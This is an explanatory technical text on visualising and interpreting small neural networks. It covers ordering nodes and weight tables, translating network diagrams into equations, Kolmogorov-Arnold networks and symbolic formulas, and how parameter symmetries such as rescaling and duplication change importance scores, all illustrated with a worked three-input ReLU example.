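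Following an input through the hidden units to the output is a path task, so crossings probably matter more in a network diagram than these averages suggest. Consistent with this, an eye-tracking experiment with 16 people (Huang, 2008, *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*) found that crossings had little effect on how people located nodes, but that lines crossing at small angles slowed their searches for paths.

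The spacing of the layers affects these angles. When the lines from two neighbouring inputs to two neighbouring hidden units cross, they meet at a right angle if the columns are as far apart as the nodes within them, but at only 28 degrees if the columns are four times as far apart. A narrower diagram can therefore be easier to follow when some crossings are unavoidable.

### Putting similar weights together

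In a table of weights, the order of the rows and columns affects which patterns a reader can see. Reordering them to reveal patterns, without changing any values, is called seriation. The barycentre rule also works here. A program calculates an average position for each row and column, sorts the table by these averages, and repeats.

Lasfar and Tóth developed a different method, patch seriation, which looks for blocks of similar values. It begins by calculating a local similarity for each cell. For the cell in row i and column j, the program compares row i with a neighbouring row k, using only column j and the columns on either side of it:

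d = √( Σ [(a_kl − a_il) / r_l]² ), summed over l = j − 1, j, j + 1

Here a_il is the value in row i and column l, and r_l is the difference between the largest and smallest values in column l. Dividing d by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The cell's local similarity, s_ij, is the average of these similarities for the rows above and below. At the edges of the table, the program uses only the rows and columns that exist.

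The patch function then adds up the products of neighbouring similarities:

P = Σ 2·(s_ij · s_(i+1)j)^q + Σ 2·(s_ij · s_i(j+1))^q

The first sum covers pairs of cells that are one above the other, and the second covers pairs that are side by side. A product is large only if both similarities are large, so P is highest when similar cells form compact blocks. Lasfar and Tóth set q to 2 or 3. Higher values of q favour smaller, tighter blocks.

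With inputs as rows and hidden units as columns, the example network has rows (2, 0) for x1, (1, 1) for x2 and (0, 1) for x3. The similarity is 0.21 between x1 and x2, 0.65 between x2 and x3, and 0 between x1 and x3. With q = 2, the order x1, x2, x3 has a P of 0.76. The order by connection weight size, x1, x3, x2, has a P of 0.55, and Garson's order, x2, x1, x3, has a P of 0.01 because it separates x2 and x3, the most similar pair. Seriation therefore puts x2 in the middle, as the barycentre rule does. But P stays the same if the order is reversed or if h1 and h2 are swapped, so P can't be used to choose which end goes at the top.

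Larger tables have too many orders to test. Lasfar and Tóth's program starts with a random order and swaps two rows or two columns at a time. It keeps a swap that raises P and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape orders that no single swap can improve. After one to five million attempts, which take a few minutes, it returns the best order it has found.

Lasfar and Tóth tried the method on networks that predict a substance's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. The 26 inputs described the chemical groups in each molecule. The nine networks, which had four, six or eight hidden units and one of three activation functions, all predicted well. After seriation, some weight tables had clear blocks, especially those of the networks with four hidden units or with the S-shaped logistic function. Several large weights linked one hidden unit to groups containing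 a particular element, such as fluorine, oxygen or nitrogen. They suggest using such tables to choose the most interpretable of several equally accurate networks.

This is a promising use, but they judged the tables by eye and did not test whether other readers understood them better. They also ran the program several times for each dataset and chose which results to show by their appearance. The search looks for blocks, so it will find some even in random numbers. Running it on a shuffled copy of the weights would show how much of the pattern is due to the search. The program also rescales each column, so a strong colour can represent a small weight if the others in that column are even smaller.

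### Keeping the order fixed for comparisons

An order that suits one network can mislead readers who compare two. Suppose a second training run produces the same example network, but with the unit that receives x1 and x2 in second place. If both networks are drawn in the order of their weight tables, one has no crossings and the other has three, so they look quite different even though they give the same output for every input.

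Sorting each network's inputs by its own importance scores makes the diagrams even harder to compare, because the inputs then change places too. In De Oña and Garrido's bus survey, the rankings differed widely between training runs. If each diagram had its own order, the top input might be punctuality in one and cleanliness in the next, and readers would have to check every label. The inputs should be in the same order in every diagram, for instance sorted by their average score over all the runs.

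Hidden units need an extra step, because the labels h1 and h2 don't refer to the same thing in different runs. A program can match the units by comparing their weights. In the two versions of the example, the first unit of one run has the same weights as the second unit of the other, with (2, 1, 0) from the inputs and 1 to the output. The distance between these two lists of weights is 0, while the distance to the wrong partner is 3. After matching, the two drawings are identical.

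In practice, two runs never produce exactly equal weights, and two units can do the same job with weights on different scales, so it is safer to match units whose activations rise and fall together on the same data. Some units may have no good match. Putting them at the end of the column, with a gap above them, avoids suggesting a match that doesn't exist.

The same applies to a single network at different stages of training. Wejchert and Tesauro's animations showed the signs of the weights settling before their sizes did. This would be hard to see if the units changed places whenever their importance changed. One solution is to use the finished network to choose the order, then keep that order for all the earlier stages.

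## How does the diagram relate to the model's equation?

A network's diagram and its equation describe the same calculation, and every part of one has a counterpart in the other:

| In the diagram | In the equation | In the example network |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden node | A sum followed by a function | h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x2) |
| An edge | A coefficient | The 2 in 2·x1 |
| A path from an input to the output | A product of coefficients | From x1 through h1 to y: 2·1 = 2 |
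| A missing edge | A missing term | No x3 in h1 |

To get the equation from the diagram, start at the output and replace each node with the calculation behind it, until only input features are left. In the example, y = h1 − h2 becomes

y = max(0, 2·x1 + x2) − max(0, x2 + x3)

To go the other way, draw a node for every input feature and every function, then a line for every term inside a function.

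Leaving out an edge deletes a term from the equation. Without the edge from x2 to h1, the first half of the equation is only max(0, 2·x1). Leaving out an edge close to the output can delete more. Without the edge from h2 to y, the equation loses its whole second half, and x3 disappears because it has no other path to y.

The diagram makes it easy to see which inputs share a hidden unit, which takes some searching in an equation with dozens of terms. It is also more compact for deep networks, because it shows each unit only once. A fully connected network with one input, ten hidden layers of two units and one output has 40 edges but 1,024 paths, so the input would appear 1,024 times in the written-out equation. Unlike the diagram, the equation gives exact outputs and can be simplified with algebra.

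### The four formulas of the example network

Each of the example's two ReLUs is either active or at zero, so the equation splits into four simpler ones:

| Active units | Condition | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2·x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 + x3 > 0 | 2·x1 − x3 |
| Only h1 | 2·x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 + x3 ≤ 0 | 2·x1 + x2 |
| Only h2 | 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x2 + x3 > 0 | −x2 − x3 |
| Neither | 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x2 + x3 ≤ 0 | 0 |

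When both hidden units are active, x2 does not appear in the formula for y, though the diagram still shows two lines leaving it. The lines are correct because x2 helps determine which formula applies. At the input (1, 1, 1), raising x2 to 5 leaves y at 1, but lowering it to −3 switches off both hidden units and y becomes 0.

Deleting an edge can add an input to the simplified formula. Without the edge from x2 to h1, nothing cancels the effect of x2 through h2, so the formula for two active units becomes 2·x1 − x2 − x3.

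How often each formula applies depends on the data. If the three inputs are independent and normally distributed around zero, both units are active in about 30% of cases, neither is active in another 30%, and each is active alone in about 20%. A small change in x2 affects the output only when exactly one unit is active, which is about 40% of cases.

Larger networks have too many formulas to list. A network with three inputs and one layer of 20 hidden units can have 1,351. The formula for a single case is still useful, because its coefficients are the slopes at that point and apply to all cases with the same active units.

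### Networks with linear activation functions

If the hidden units pass on their totals unchanged, one formula applies everywhere. The example network becomes

y = (2·x1 + x2) − (x2 + x3) = 2·x1 − x3

Each input now has a single coefficient, the sum of the products of the weights along its paths. These coefficients (2, 0 and −1) are the connection weight sums, so this score is exact in a linear network, although it can be misleading in one with ReLUs. The diagram still shows a hidden layer that no longer appears in the formula.

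Partial least squares, a standard method for studying metabolites (small molecules in blood, urine or tissue), has the same structure. It compresses many measurements into a few weighted sums, then predicts from those. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, point out that a network with one linear hidden layer differs from partial least squares only in how training finds the weights.

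They then trained a network with two hidden units and S-shaped activation functions, for which the collapse is no longer exact. Its task was to distinguish the urine of 43 people with gastric cancer from that of 40 healthy people, using 52 metabolites. The network's connection weight sums had a correlation of 0.85 with the coefficients from partial least squares. Twenty-three metabolites contributed significantly in the linear model and 25 in the network, with 17 common to both.

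Mendez and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that connection weight sums are valid. But the network was hardly better than the linear model at classifying new samples (0.90 against 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it may have learned something close to a weighted sum. If so, the two sets of numbers would have to be similar. We can learn little from this comparison about networks that rely heavily on the curved parts of their activation functions.

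### Networks with a function on every edge

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each edge carries a learned function φ of one variable, and the nodes only add:

value of node j = Σ_i φ_ij(value of node i)

Liu, Wang and colleagues named the design after a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold (*KAN*, 2024). According to the theorem, one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range. Those one-variable functions can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues allow any number of layers and nodes, assuming that most functions in science can then be built from smooth ones.

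The example network is easy to rewrite as a KAN. The edges into h1 carry the functions 2·x1 and x2, and the edges into h2 carry x2 and x3. The ReLUs move from the hidden nodes to the edges leaving them, which carry max(0, h1) and −max(0, h2). A plot of this KAN would show a small graph on each edge. Four of the graphs would be straight lines, and two would bend at zero.

In a trained KAN, each function is usually the sum of two curves. One is a fixed curve that resembles a smooth ReLU, and the other is a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Training adjusts the shape of the spline and the size of both parts.

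Liu and colleagues score each edge by the average size of what it delivers over N cases:

edge score = (1/N) · Σ |φ(x)|

The score sets how solid the edge looks in the plot:

opacity = tanh(3 · score)

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. A score of 0.1 gives an opacity of 29%, a score of 0.5 gives 91%, and any score above 1 gives more than 99%. Weak edges fade from view, but a reader can't tell a score of 1 from a score of 4.

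Training also adds two penalties to the prediction error so that more edges fade. One is the sum of all the edge scores. The other is the entropy of the scores in each layer, −Σ p·log p, where p is an edge's share of the layer's total. Entropy is low when a few edges account for nearly all of the total.

Pruning then removes entire hidden nodes. For each node, the program finds the highest score among the edges entering it and the highest among those leaving it. By default, it keeps the node only if both scores are above 0.01, so it removes a node that has strong inputs but no influence on later nodes.

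### From the plot to a formula

If a curve looks like a known function f, the user can replace it with c·f(a·x + b) + d. The program tries many values of a and b, and finds the best c and d for each pair by linear regression. The constants are needed because the network may have learned a shifted or stretched version of the function.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on data from a formula they chose themselves, exp(sin(π·s) + t²), where s and t are the inputs:

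1. They train a KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. Its plot has 15 curves, but the penalties fade most of them, and four of the hidden nodes look useless.
2. Pruning removes those four nodes, leaving three curves.
3. The curve from s looks like a sine, the curve from t like a parabola, and the curve to the output like an exponential. The user replaces all three with these functions. For users who don't recognise a curve, the software suggests candidates.
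4. Training continues, but only the constants a, b, c and d can still change. The error falls to the level of the computer's rounding errors.
5. The software follows the edges from the inputs to the output and prints 1.0·e^(1.0·t² + 1.0·sin(3.14·s)).

The hidden node computes the sum inside the exponential, so each part of the final plot matches a part of the formula. The formula was a favourable test case because a KAN with one hidden node can represent it exactly.

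Simple formulas don't always give simple plots. A KAN has no multiplication, so when Liu and colleagues trained one on the product s·t, the network used the identity 2·s·t = (s + t)² − (s² + t²). The pruned plot has two hidden nodes, and the learned functions appear as straight lines and parabolas. A reader has to know the identity to see that the network multiplies s and t. For division, a KAN used s/t = exp(log s − log t). *KAN 2.0* (2024) adds nodes that multiply, which reduces the plot for s·t to one multiplication node and straight lines.

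The same paper presents a program that does the reverse, turning a formula into a graph. It breaks the formula into a tree of operations and moves all the variables to the input layer, using extra edges that pass values on unchanged. It then merges the copies of each variable. The program succeeded on all 120 equations in a collection from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks.

One formula can have several diagrams. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build a KAN by hand for (s + t)/(1 + s·t), the formula for adding velocities in relativity. After training and pruning, a KAN with only two layers approximated the formula well. They later explained this with a trick known to physicists, rewriting the formula as tanh(artanh s + artanh t), which needs only one addition between two layers of curves.

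### Revised scores for edges

Like weight times activation, the original edge score measures only an edge's effect on the next node, not its effect further downstream. It also includes constants, so adding 10 to one function that enters a node and subtracting 10 from another changes both scores but leaves the node's value the same.

*KAN 2.0* replaces it with scores that start at the output and work backwards. The output node gets a score of 1. For the rest,

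edge score = score of the node it enters · (standard deviation of the edge / standard deviation of that node)

node score = sum of the scores of the edges leaving it

Both standard deviations are over the whole dataset. For the example network and the four cases (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −2), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, −2), the scores are:

| Edge | Function | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
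| x1 to h1 | 2·x1 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 to h1 | x2 | 2 | 0.77 |
| x2 to h2 | x2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| x3 to h2 | x3 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| h1 to y | max(0, h1) | 4 | 0.77 |
| h2 to y | −max(0, h2) | 1.75 | 1.14 |

All six edges would look solid with the original scores. The edge from x1 disappears with the revised scores because x1 is 1 in all four cases. Permutation importance is likewise zero for a constant input.

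*KAN 2.0* tests the new scores on the formula (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)², in which all four inputs matter equally. The new scores were equal, while the original ones made x3 and x4 look more important.

Murthy, Radhakrishnan and Sinha (2026), in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, also pass edge scores through the whole network to map which parts of a brain scan matter for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The method accounts for every path, but its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The maps highlight regions that earlier research had linked to the disease.

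A physics study shows what a complete set of scores looks like. Dai, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension*, trained a KAN to decide whether a quantum state of interacting particles is spread out or localised. It has four inputs, five hidden nodes and 25 edges:

| Edge | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From inverse participation ratio (log) | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.191 |
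| From Shannon entropy | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.136 | 0.010 |
| From hybridisation parameter | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| From mean level-spacing ratio | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| To the output | 0.175 | 0.168 | 0.289 | 0.175 | 0.194 |

Their plot sets line opacity with tanh and draws the 11 edges with scores below 0.03 as dashed lines. The entropy input has four solid lines to the hidden nodes and the participation ratio has three, so they conclude that these two inputs play the larger role. The other two inputs have one solid line each, and both scores are so close to the threshold that raising it to 0.04 would make those lines dashed.

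The paper defines an edge's score as the average size of the slope of the error with respect to the edge's function. The scores in the diagram can't have been calculated that way, because all the edges into a node share one slope, as in attribution patching, and so would have equal scores. The scores into node 1 range from 0.001 to 0.174. The numbers fit the method from *KAN 2.0*, because the five scores into the output add up to almost exactly 1, and those into each hidden node add up to slightly more than the score of the edge leaving it. The software probably used that method, which would make the scores measures of variation rather than slopes.

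### Graphs made of named functions

Another approach is to use only named functions from the start. *An Approach to Symbolic Regression Using Feyn* (Broløs, Machado and colleagues, 2021) describes QLattice, a program from the company Abzu that searches for a graph and its equation together. Each node in the graph applies an operation from a short list, including addition, multiplication, squaring, logarithms and exponentials. The program generates thousands of these graphs, fits them to the data, and makes structures like the best ones more likely in the next round.

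In one example, the graph predicts whether a breast tumour is benign from the average area of its cell nuclei and the number of dents in their outlines. Both inputs enter a single linear node. One command converts the graph into an equation that takes a weighted sum of the inputs and uses an S-shaped function to turn it into a probability. The conversion requires no curve fitting, so the equation equals the model except for rounding.

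In *Model signal*, a page of the QLattice documentation, Broløs and Cave explain that the software can also colour each node of the graph by the correlation between its values and the output variable, from red for −1 through white for 0 to green for 1. If the correlation is about 0.05 stronger at a node than at its inputs, those inputs are important. Otherwise, the node is probably unnecessary.

This rule can fail when nodes work together. For the four cases above, with the network's own outputs as the correct answers, the correlation with the output is −0.96 for x3 and −0.75 for h2. h2 looks unnecessary because the signal gets weaker from x3 to h2, but removing it would change the outputs from 1, 3, 1 and 4 to 3, 3, 5 and 5. The colours show how well each node alone predicts the output, which is different from its role in the equation.

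### Formulas for single hidden units

Ordinary networks have no functions on their edges to replace, but a formula may still describe what one hidden unit responds to. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, assume that a unit computes φ(g(x)), where g is a simple formula and φ is an unknown, possibly complicated function that never gives the same value for two different values of g. By the chain rule,

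slopes of the unit = φ′(g) · slopes of g

The factor φ′(g) is the same for every input, so it changes the size of the slopes but not their ratios. Their program therefore searches for a formula whose slopes have the same ratios as the unit's. When h1 is active, for example, its slopes are 2, 1 and 0. The formulas 2·x1 + x2, 4·x1 + 2·x2 and (2·x1 + x2)³ all have slopes in this ratio, and the program would tend to return a simple one.

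Patel and Wetzel tested the method on networks that classify whether two observations belong together, such as two measurements of the same moving particle. A particle's energy stays constant as it moves, so a network can use it to identify a match. In one experiment, the energy was ½v² + ½x² + e^(x + 1), where v is the speed and x the position. The program found v² + x² + e^(x + 1.684), which is almost exactly twice the energy.

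Such a formula shows which inputs give the unit equal activations, but not what those activations are. It can label a node in a diagram, but without φ it can't replace the node in the equation. All the tests involved known quantities with short formulas, and a hidden unit in another network may not have a short formula.

### What if the curves match no formula?

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) object that the curves in trained KANs often don't resemble any simple function, even when the predictions are accurate. In one of their tests, a standard KAN learned sin(x)/x accurately, but no short formula matched any of the curves that mattered.

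This can happen in the example network. Adding any wavy curve to both functions that leave x2 does not change any prediction as long as h1 and h2 stay active, because the waves cancel at the output. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it does not favour the straight lines.

Fitting formulas afterwards can't fix this. Bagrow and Bongard point out that the usual procedure converts each curve separately, regardless of the effect on the rest of the network, and that training never includes symbolic forms. To measure this, they define symbolic fidelity as the share of active edges whose curves a short formula can match closely. An edge is active if its variance exceeds both 1% of the variance of the sum it enters and a tiny fraction of the output's variance.

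Some poor fits are harmless. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) fits simple functions to the curves of KANs that solve an equation from fluid dynamics, and finds that the poorly fitted curves are nearly constant and contribute little. Such curves don't explain the failure on sin(x)/x, because symbolic fidelity already leaves out edges that hardly vary.

Bagrow and Bongard's solution, called S2KAN, makes named functions available during training. Each edge starts with a list of candidates, such as x, sin x, 1/x and log |x|, plus a spline. Every candidate has a gate that training can open or close. Apart from a small constant, the program minimises

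½ · log(mean squared error) + β · k · log(n) / (2n)

where k is a weighted count of the open gates, n is the number of training cases, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A candidate survives only if it reduces the error enough to justify its cost. If the named functions don't suffice, the spline stays.

On sin(x)/x, S2KAN reached a symbolic fidelity of 100%, compared with 0% for the standard KAN. It generally scored higher on other tasks too, often with much smaller networks. Part of this advantage may come from the measure, which can favour networks built from the functions it tests for.

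Other researchers have moved the search for formulas into training. *Symbolic-KAN* (2026) uses gates to select named functions. It recovers simple targets such as x², but finds only an approximation for a harder function. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) recovers cos(x² + y), which the standard KAN software struggles to recover. Partway through training, it had found the equivalent but longer sin(x² + y + π/2).

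A different remedy is to have fewer curves. In *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025), Bagrow and Bongard put a gate on every edge and let each layer receive values from all earlier layers, so that training can bypass layers it doesn't need. For sin(x + y²), networks without gates fitted well but had unrecognisable curves, while the curves in gated networks clearly resembled a sine and a square. They also tried real data, predicting the strength of concrete and the temperature at which materials become superconducting:

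| Data | Penalty β | Functions in use | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Standard KAN | 351 | 5.04 MPa |
| Concrete | 0.01 | 64 | 4.25 MPa |
| Concrete | 0.1 | 7 | 6.79 MPa |
| Superconductors | Standard KAN | 80 | 19.38 K |
| Superconductors | 0.01 | 69 | 20.71 K |
| Superconductors | 0.1 | 22 | 17.83 K |

The smaller network was also more accurate with the right penalty, but that penalty differed between the two datasets. On a model of three interacting species, neither the gates nor the extra connections gave a clear benefit.

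A small network is also not a formula. The best network for concrete still has 64 curves, too many for most readers to combine in their heads. The stronger penalty reduced the network for x³ + x² + x to a single curve from input to output, but that curve is just a graph of the function, and the reader still has to recognise the polynomial.

### When is the equation equal to the network?

An equation is exact if it gives the same output as the network for every input. The example network's four formulas, together with their conditions, are exact in this sense, and so is the single formula of a linear network. A KAN with its original spline curves also has an exact equation, because splines are formulas. *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a paper on modelling materials, notes this but describes splines as hard to interpret. It replaces them with named functions and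 warns that a replacement can fail to reproduce the original curve.

Most published formulas from KANs are therefore approximations. *KAN-SR* (2025) trades some accuracy for simplicity by choosing each replacement according to both its error and its complexity. Small errors can grow on the way to the output. In the network for exp(sin(π·s) + t²), an error of 0.1 in the hidden node changes the output by about 10%. The whole formula can fit poorly even when every edge fits well, so its outputs should be compared with the network's on the same data.

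A formula can also match the data better than the network it came from. Liu and colleagues replaced the curves and then continued training, which produced a new network. The final formula equals this new network and matches the function that generated the data, but it differs slightly from the network in the earlier plot.

Liu and colleagues' study of knots shows how much a formula's appearance can vary. Mathematicians working with Google DeepMind had found a short formula that predicts a knot's signature, a whole number used to tell knots apart, from three geometric quantities. It is right for 83.1% of knots. Liu and colleagues extracted formulas from three KANs of increasing size, and these formulas were right for 62.6%, 71.9% and 84.0% of knots, respectively.

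The most accurate of these is a long nest of exponentials, sines and tangents, while the mathematicians' formula is a single fraction. Their outputs agree almost perfectly (r² = 0.997), so the sines in the long formula don't show that anything about knots is periodic. The program just used them to approximate the shape of the function. Bagrow and Bongard also warn that a network can have a simple formula on every edge and still give a cumbersome equation overall.

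## Can one model produce different diagrams?

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. A diagram that bases its line widths on the weights will look different for each network. A change to a network's weights that does not change its output for any input is called a parameter symmetry.

### Five changes that leave the function untouched

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds v·φ(z) to the output. Here z is the unit's weighted total including its bias, φ is the activation function and v is the outgoing weight. Five changes keep the sum the same:

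1. Reordering the hidden units. The output is a sum, and the order of addition doesn't matter.
2. Rescaling a ReLU unit. For any positive α, max(0, α·z) = α·max(0, z). If the incoming weights and the bias grow by a factor of α and the outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor, the unit adds (v/α)·max(0, α·z) = v·max(0, z), as before.
3. Flipping the signs around a tanh unit. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), it follows that (−v)·tanh(−z) = v·tanh(z).
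4. Duplicating a unit and halving its outgoing weight. The two copies together add (v/2)·φ(z) + (v/2)·φ(z) = v·φ(z).
5. Adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero. It adds 0·φ(z) = 0, whatever its incoming weights are.

In the example network, scaling h1 by 10 gives it incoming weights of 20 and 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. The table shows the line widths, with 6 points for the largest weight in each drawing:

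| Edge | Original weight | Width | Weight after rescaling | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| x3 to h2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| h1 to y | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| h2 to y | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the program hides every weight smaller than 0.5. The original drawing keeps all its lines, but the rescaled one loses the line from h1 to y. Its two thickest lines now stop at h1, and the drawing no longer shows the path that contributes +3 at (1, 1, 1). If the program also deletes that edge from the network, the output drops from 1 to −2.

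Duplicating h1 affects the ablation scores instead. Removing h1 from the original network lowers the output at (1, 1, 1) by 3, but removing one of two equally weighted copies lowers it by only 1.5. Each copy now seems less important than h2, whose removal changes the output by 2. The copies' outgoing weights only have to add up to 1, so they could also be 6 and −5. Removing the first copy would then lower the output by 18, and removing the second would raise it by 15.

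Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, list these changes along with some less obvious ones. One of them relies on the identity max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z). Applied to both hidden units of the example, it gives

y = (2·x1 − x3) + max(0, −2·x1 − x2) − max(0, −x2 − x3)

Two ReLUs can compute the part in brackets, because u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u) for any number u. This network has four hidden units. Two of them receive both x1 and x3, but no unit in the original does, so even the pattern of connections differs between the two versions.

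Larger networks have the same symmetries and often more, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Batch normalisation, a common step, rescales each unit's totals to a standard spread, so multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same positive number has no effect on the output, even if no other weights change. In an attention head, one table of weights produces "queries" and another produces "keys", and only the products of queries and keys matter. A matching change to the key weights can cancel any invertible mixing of the query weights, so a single weight in either table has no fixed meaning.

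### Which scores survive?

A score survives rescaling if the factor α cancels out. Activation times gradient survives because the activation grows by α and the slope shrinks by α. The next table also shows what happens when h1 is duplicated with half the outgoing weight for each copy:

| Score | Rescaling a ReLU unit | Duplicating h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight (line width) | changes | outgoing weight halves |
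| Variance of the activation | changes | same for each copy |
| Modified Garson percentage | changes | same |
| Garson's percentage | same | changes |
| Connection weight product | same | halves for each copy, same in total |
| Activation times gradient, zero ablation | same | halves for each copy, same in total |
| Slopes, Shapley values and permutation importance of inputs | same | same |

The scores in the last row depend only on the network's outputs, so no symmetry can change them. Connection weight sums are almost as robust. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, an input's sum equals the output when that input is 1 minus the output when it is −1, with all other inputs at 0. For x1, that is 2 − 0 = 2. So all such networks that compute the same function have the same sums, including the version with four hidden units.

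Rescaling doesn't change Garson's percentages, but duplicating a hidden unit does. With two copies of h1, x1 rises from 33.3% to 44.4% and overtakes x2, which falls from 41.7% to 38.9%. Adding a nearly idle unit has an even larger effect. If a third unit receives only x3 and has an outgoing weight of one millionth, x3 rises from 25% to 50%, because the outgoing weight cancels in the formula. A good score for a ReLU network must be unaffected by rescaling, but these examples show that this is not enough.

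In deeper ReLU networks, rescaling the hidden units doesn't change the product of all the weights along a path, because each unit's factor multiplies one weight and divides the next. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) use these products to study training. But they count about 10^53 paths in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, which is far too many to list or draw.

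A more practical remedy is to put every unit on a standard scale before drawing. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes a balanced version of each ReLU unit, in which the incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). For h1, the balanced incoming weights are 1.34 and 0.67 and the outgoing weight is 1.50 in both the original and the rescaled network. The paper uses balancing to steer training, but a program could also apply it to a trained network. The line widths would still depend on a convention, but it would be the same for every network.

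Networks with tanh units don't need this step because their weights can't be rescaled freely, since tanh(α·z) does not in general equal α·tanh(z). But negating a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights still leaves the network's output unchanged, and it swaps the colours of all the unit's lines.

### A pruning score based on the output

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, examines how rescaling affects pruning. One existing method prunes the hidden units whose activations vary least, replacing each with its average activation. Asiaee instead scores a unit by how much this replacement would change the logits, the numbers a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities.

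If unit h has an average activation of m and feeds directly into the logits with weights v_k, replacing h by m changes logit k by v_k·(m − h). Squaring these changes, adding them up over the logits and averaging over the data gives

logit score of h = Var(h) · Σ_k v_k²

Asiaee proves that this score is the same for every rescaled version of a ReLU network. Rescaling a unit by α multiplies its variance by α² and divides its sum of squared weights by α², so the two changes cancel. If units are ranked by variance alone, however, rescaling each one by a different factor can produce any ranking of the units whose activations vary.

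In the example network, over the four cases (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −2), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, −2), the variance is 1 for h1 and 2.19 for h2. A program that removes the unit with the lower variance would remove h1. Scaling h1 by 10 raises its variance to 100, so the program would remove h2 instead. The logit scores are 1 for h1 and 2.19 for h2 both before and after scaling.

Asiaee tested this on two image classifiers, multiplying each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Each method then chose half the units to keep, before and after the rescaling. The overlap below is the number of units kept both times, divided by the number kept at least once:

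| Classifier | Logit score | Variance | Size of weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 256 units | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-56, 64 units | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For variance and weight size, the units the method kept the first time barely predicted which ones it would keep the second time. Narrowing the factors to between 0.1 and 10 improved the prediction only slightly.

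These factors were artificial, though, and without them the advantage nearly disappears. When Asiaee kept 75% of the small network's units and swapped activations between images, the pruned network chose the same class as the full one 85.8% of the time with the logit score and 85.0% with variance. In a small image transformer that Asiaee pruned and then trained further, every method, including random pruning, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy. The logit score's consistency across equivalent networks therefore doesn't mean that it finds better units in an ordinary one.

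The score also changes under some symmetries. If h1 is split into two copies, each has the same variance as the original but half the outgoing weight, so each gets a quarter of the original score. A program could then remove both copies because each looks unimportant.

### The same problem in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A KAN can be rewritten in even more ways because its edges carry functions. One function can shift the value of a hidden node if the next function shifts it back. In the KAN version of the example, the edge from x3 to h2 could carry x3 + 10 and the edge from h2 to y could carry −max(0, h2 − 10). The outputs stay the same, but over the four cases above, the original score of the edge from x3 rises from 1.5 to 9.5. The revised scores in *KAN 2.0* don't change.

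Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, criticise the original scores for depending on the input coordinates. Their method, ShapKAN, gives each hidden node a Shapley value, calculated from the KAN's average output when only a given group of nodes in the layer pass on their outputs. For layers with fewer than eight nodes, the program tries every group. For wider layers, it samples random orderings of the nodes and pairs each with its reverse to make the estimates more precise. ShapKAN prunes the hidden layer closest to the inputs first, then recalculates the scores for the next one.

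Their experiments change the data rather than the coordinates. They trained KANs with five hidden nodes on inputs between −1 and 1, then scored the nodes on the full range and on each half of it. These are the average scores over 50 runs for exp(sin(π·s) + t²), in per cent:

| Method | Range of inputs | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −1 to 1 | 2 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
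| Original score | −1 to 0 | 10 | 32 | 51 | 36 | 46 |
| Original score | 0 to 1 | 4 | 26 | 38 | 45 | 26 |
| ShapKAN | −1 to 1 | 7 | 32 | 45 | 1 | 15 |
| ShapKAN | −1 to 0 | 13 | 20 | 53 | 13 | 3 |
| ShapKAN | 0 to 1 | 7 | 37 | 38 | 6 | 13 |

The original score ranks a different node first in each range, while ShapKAN always ranks node 3 first. Only the rankings are comparable, because the original scores in the second row add up to 175%. ShapKAN's scores are more stable than the original ones, but they still change between ranges.

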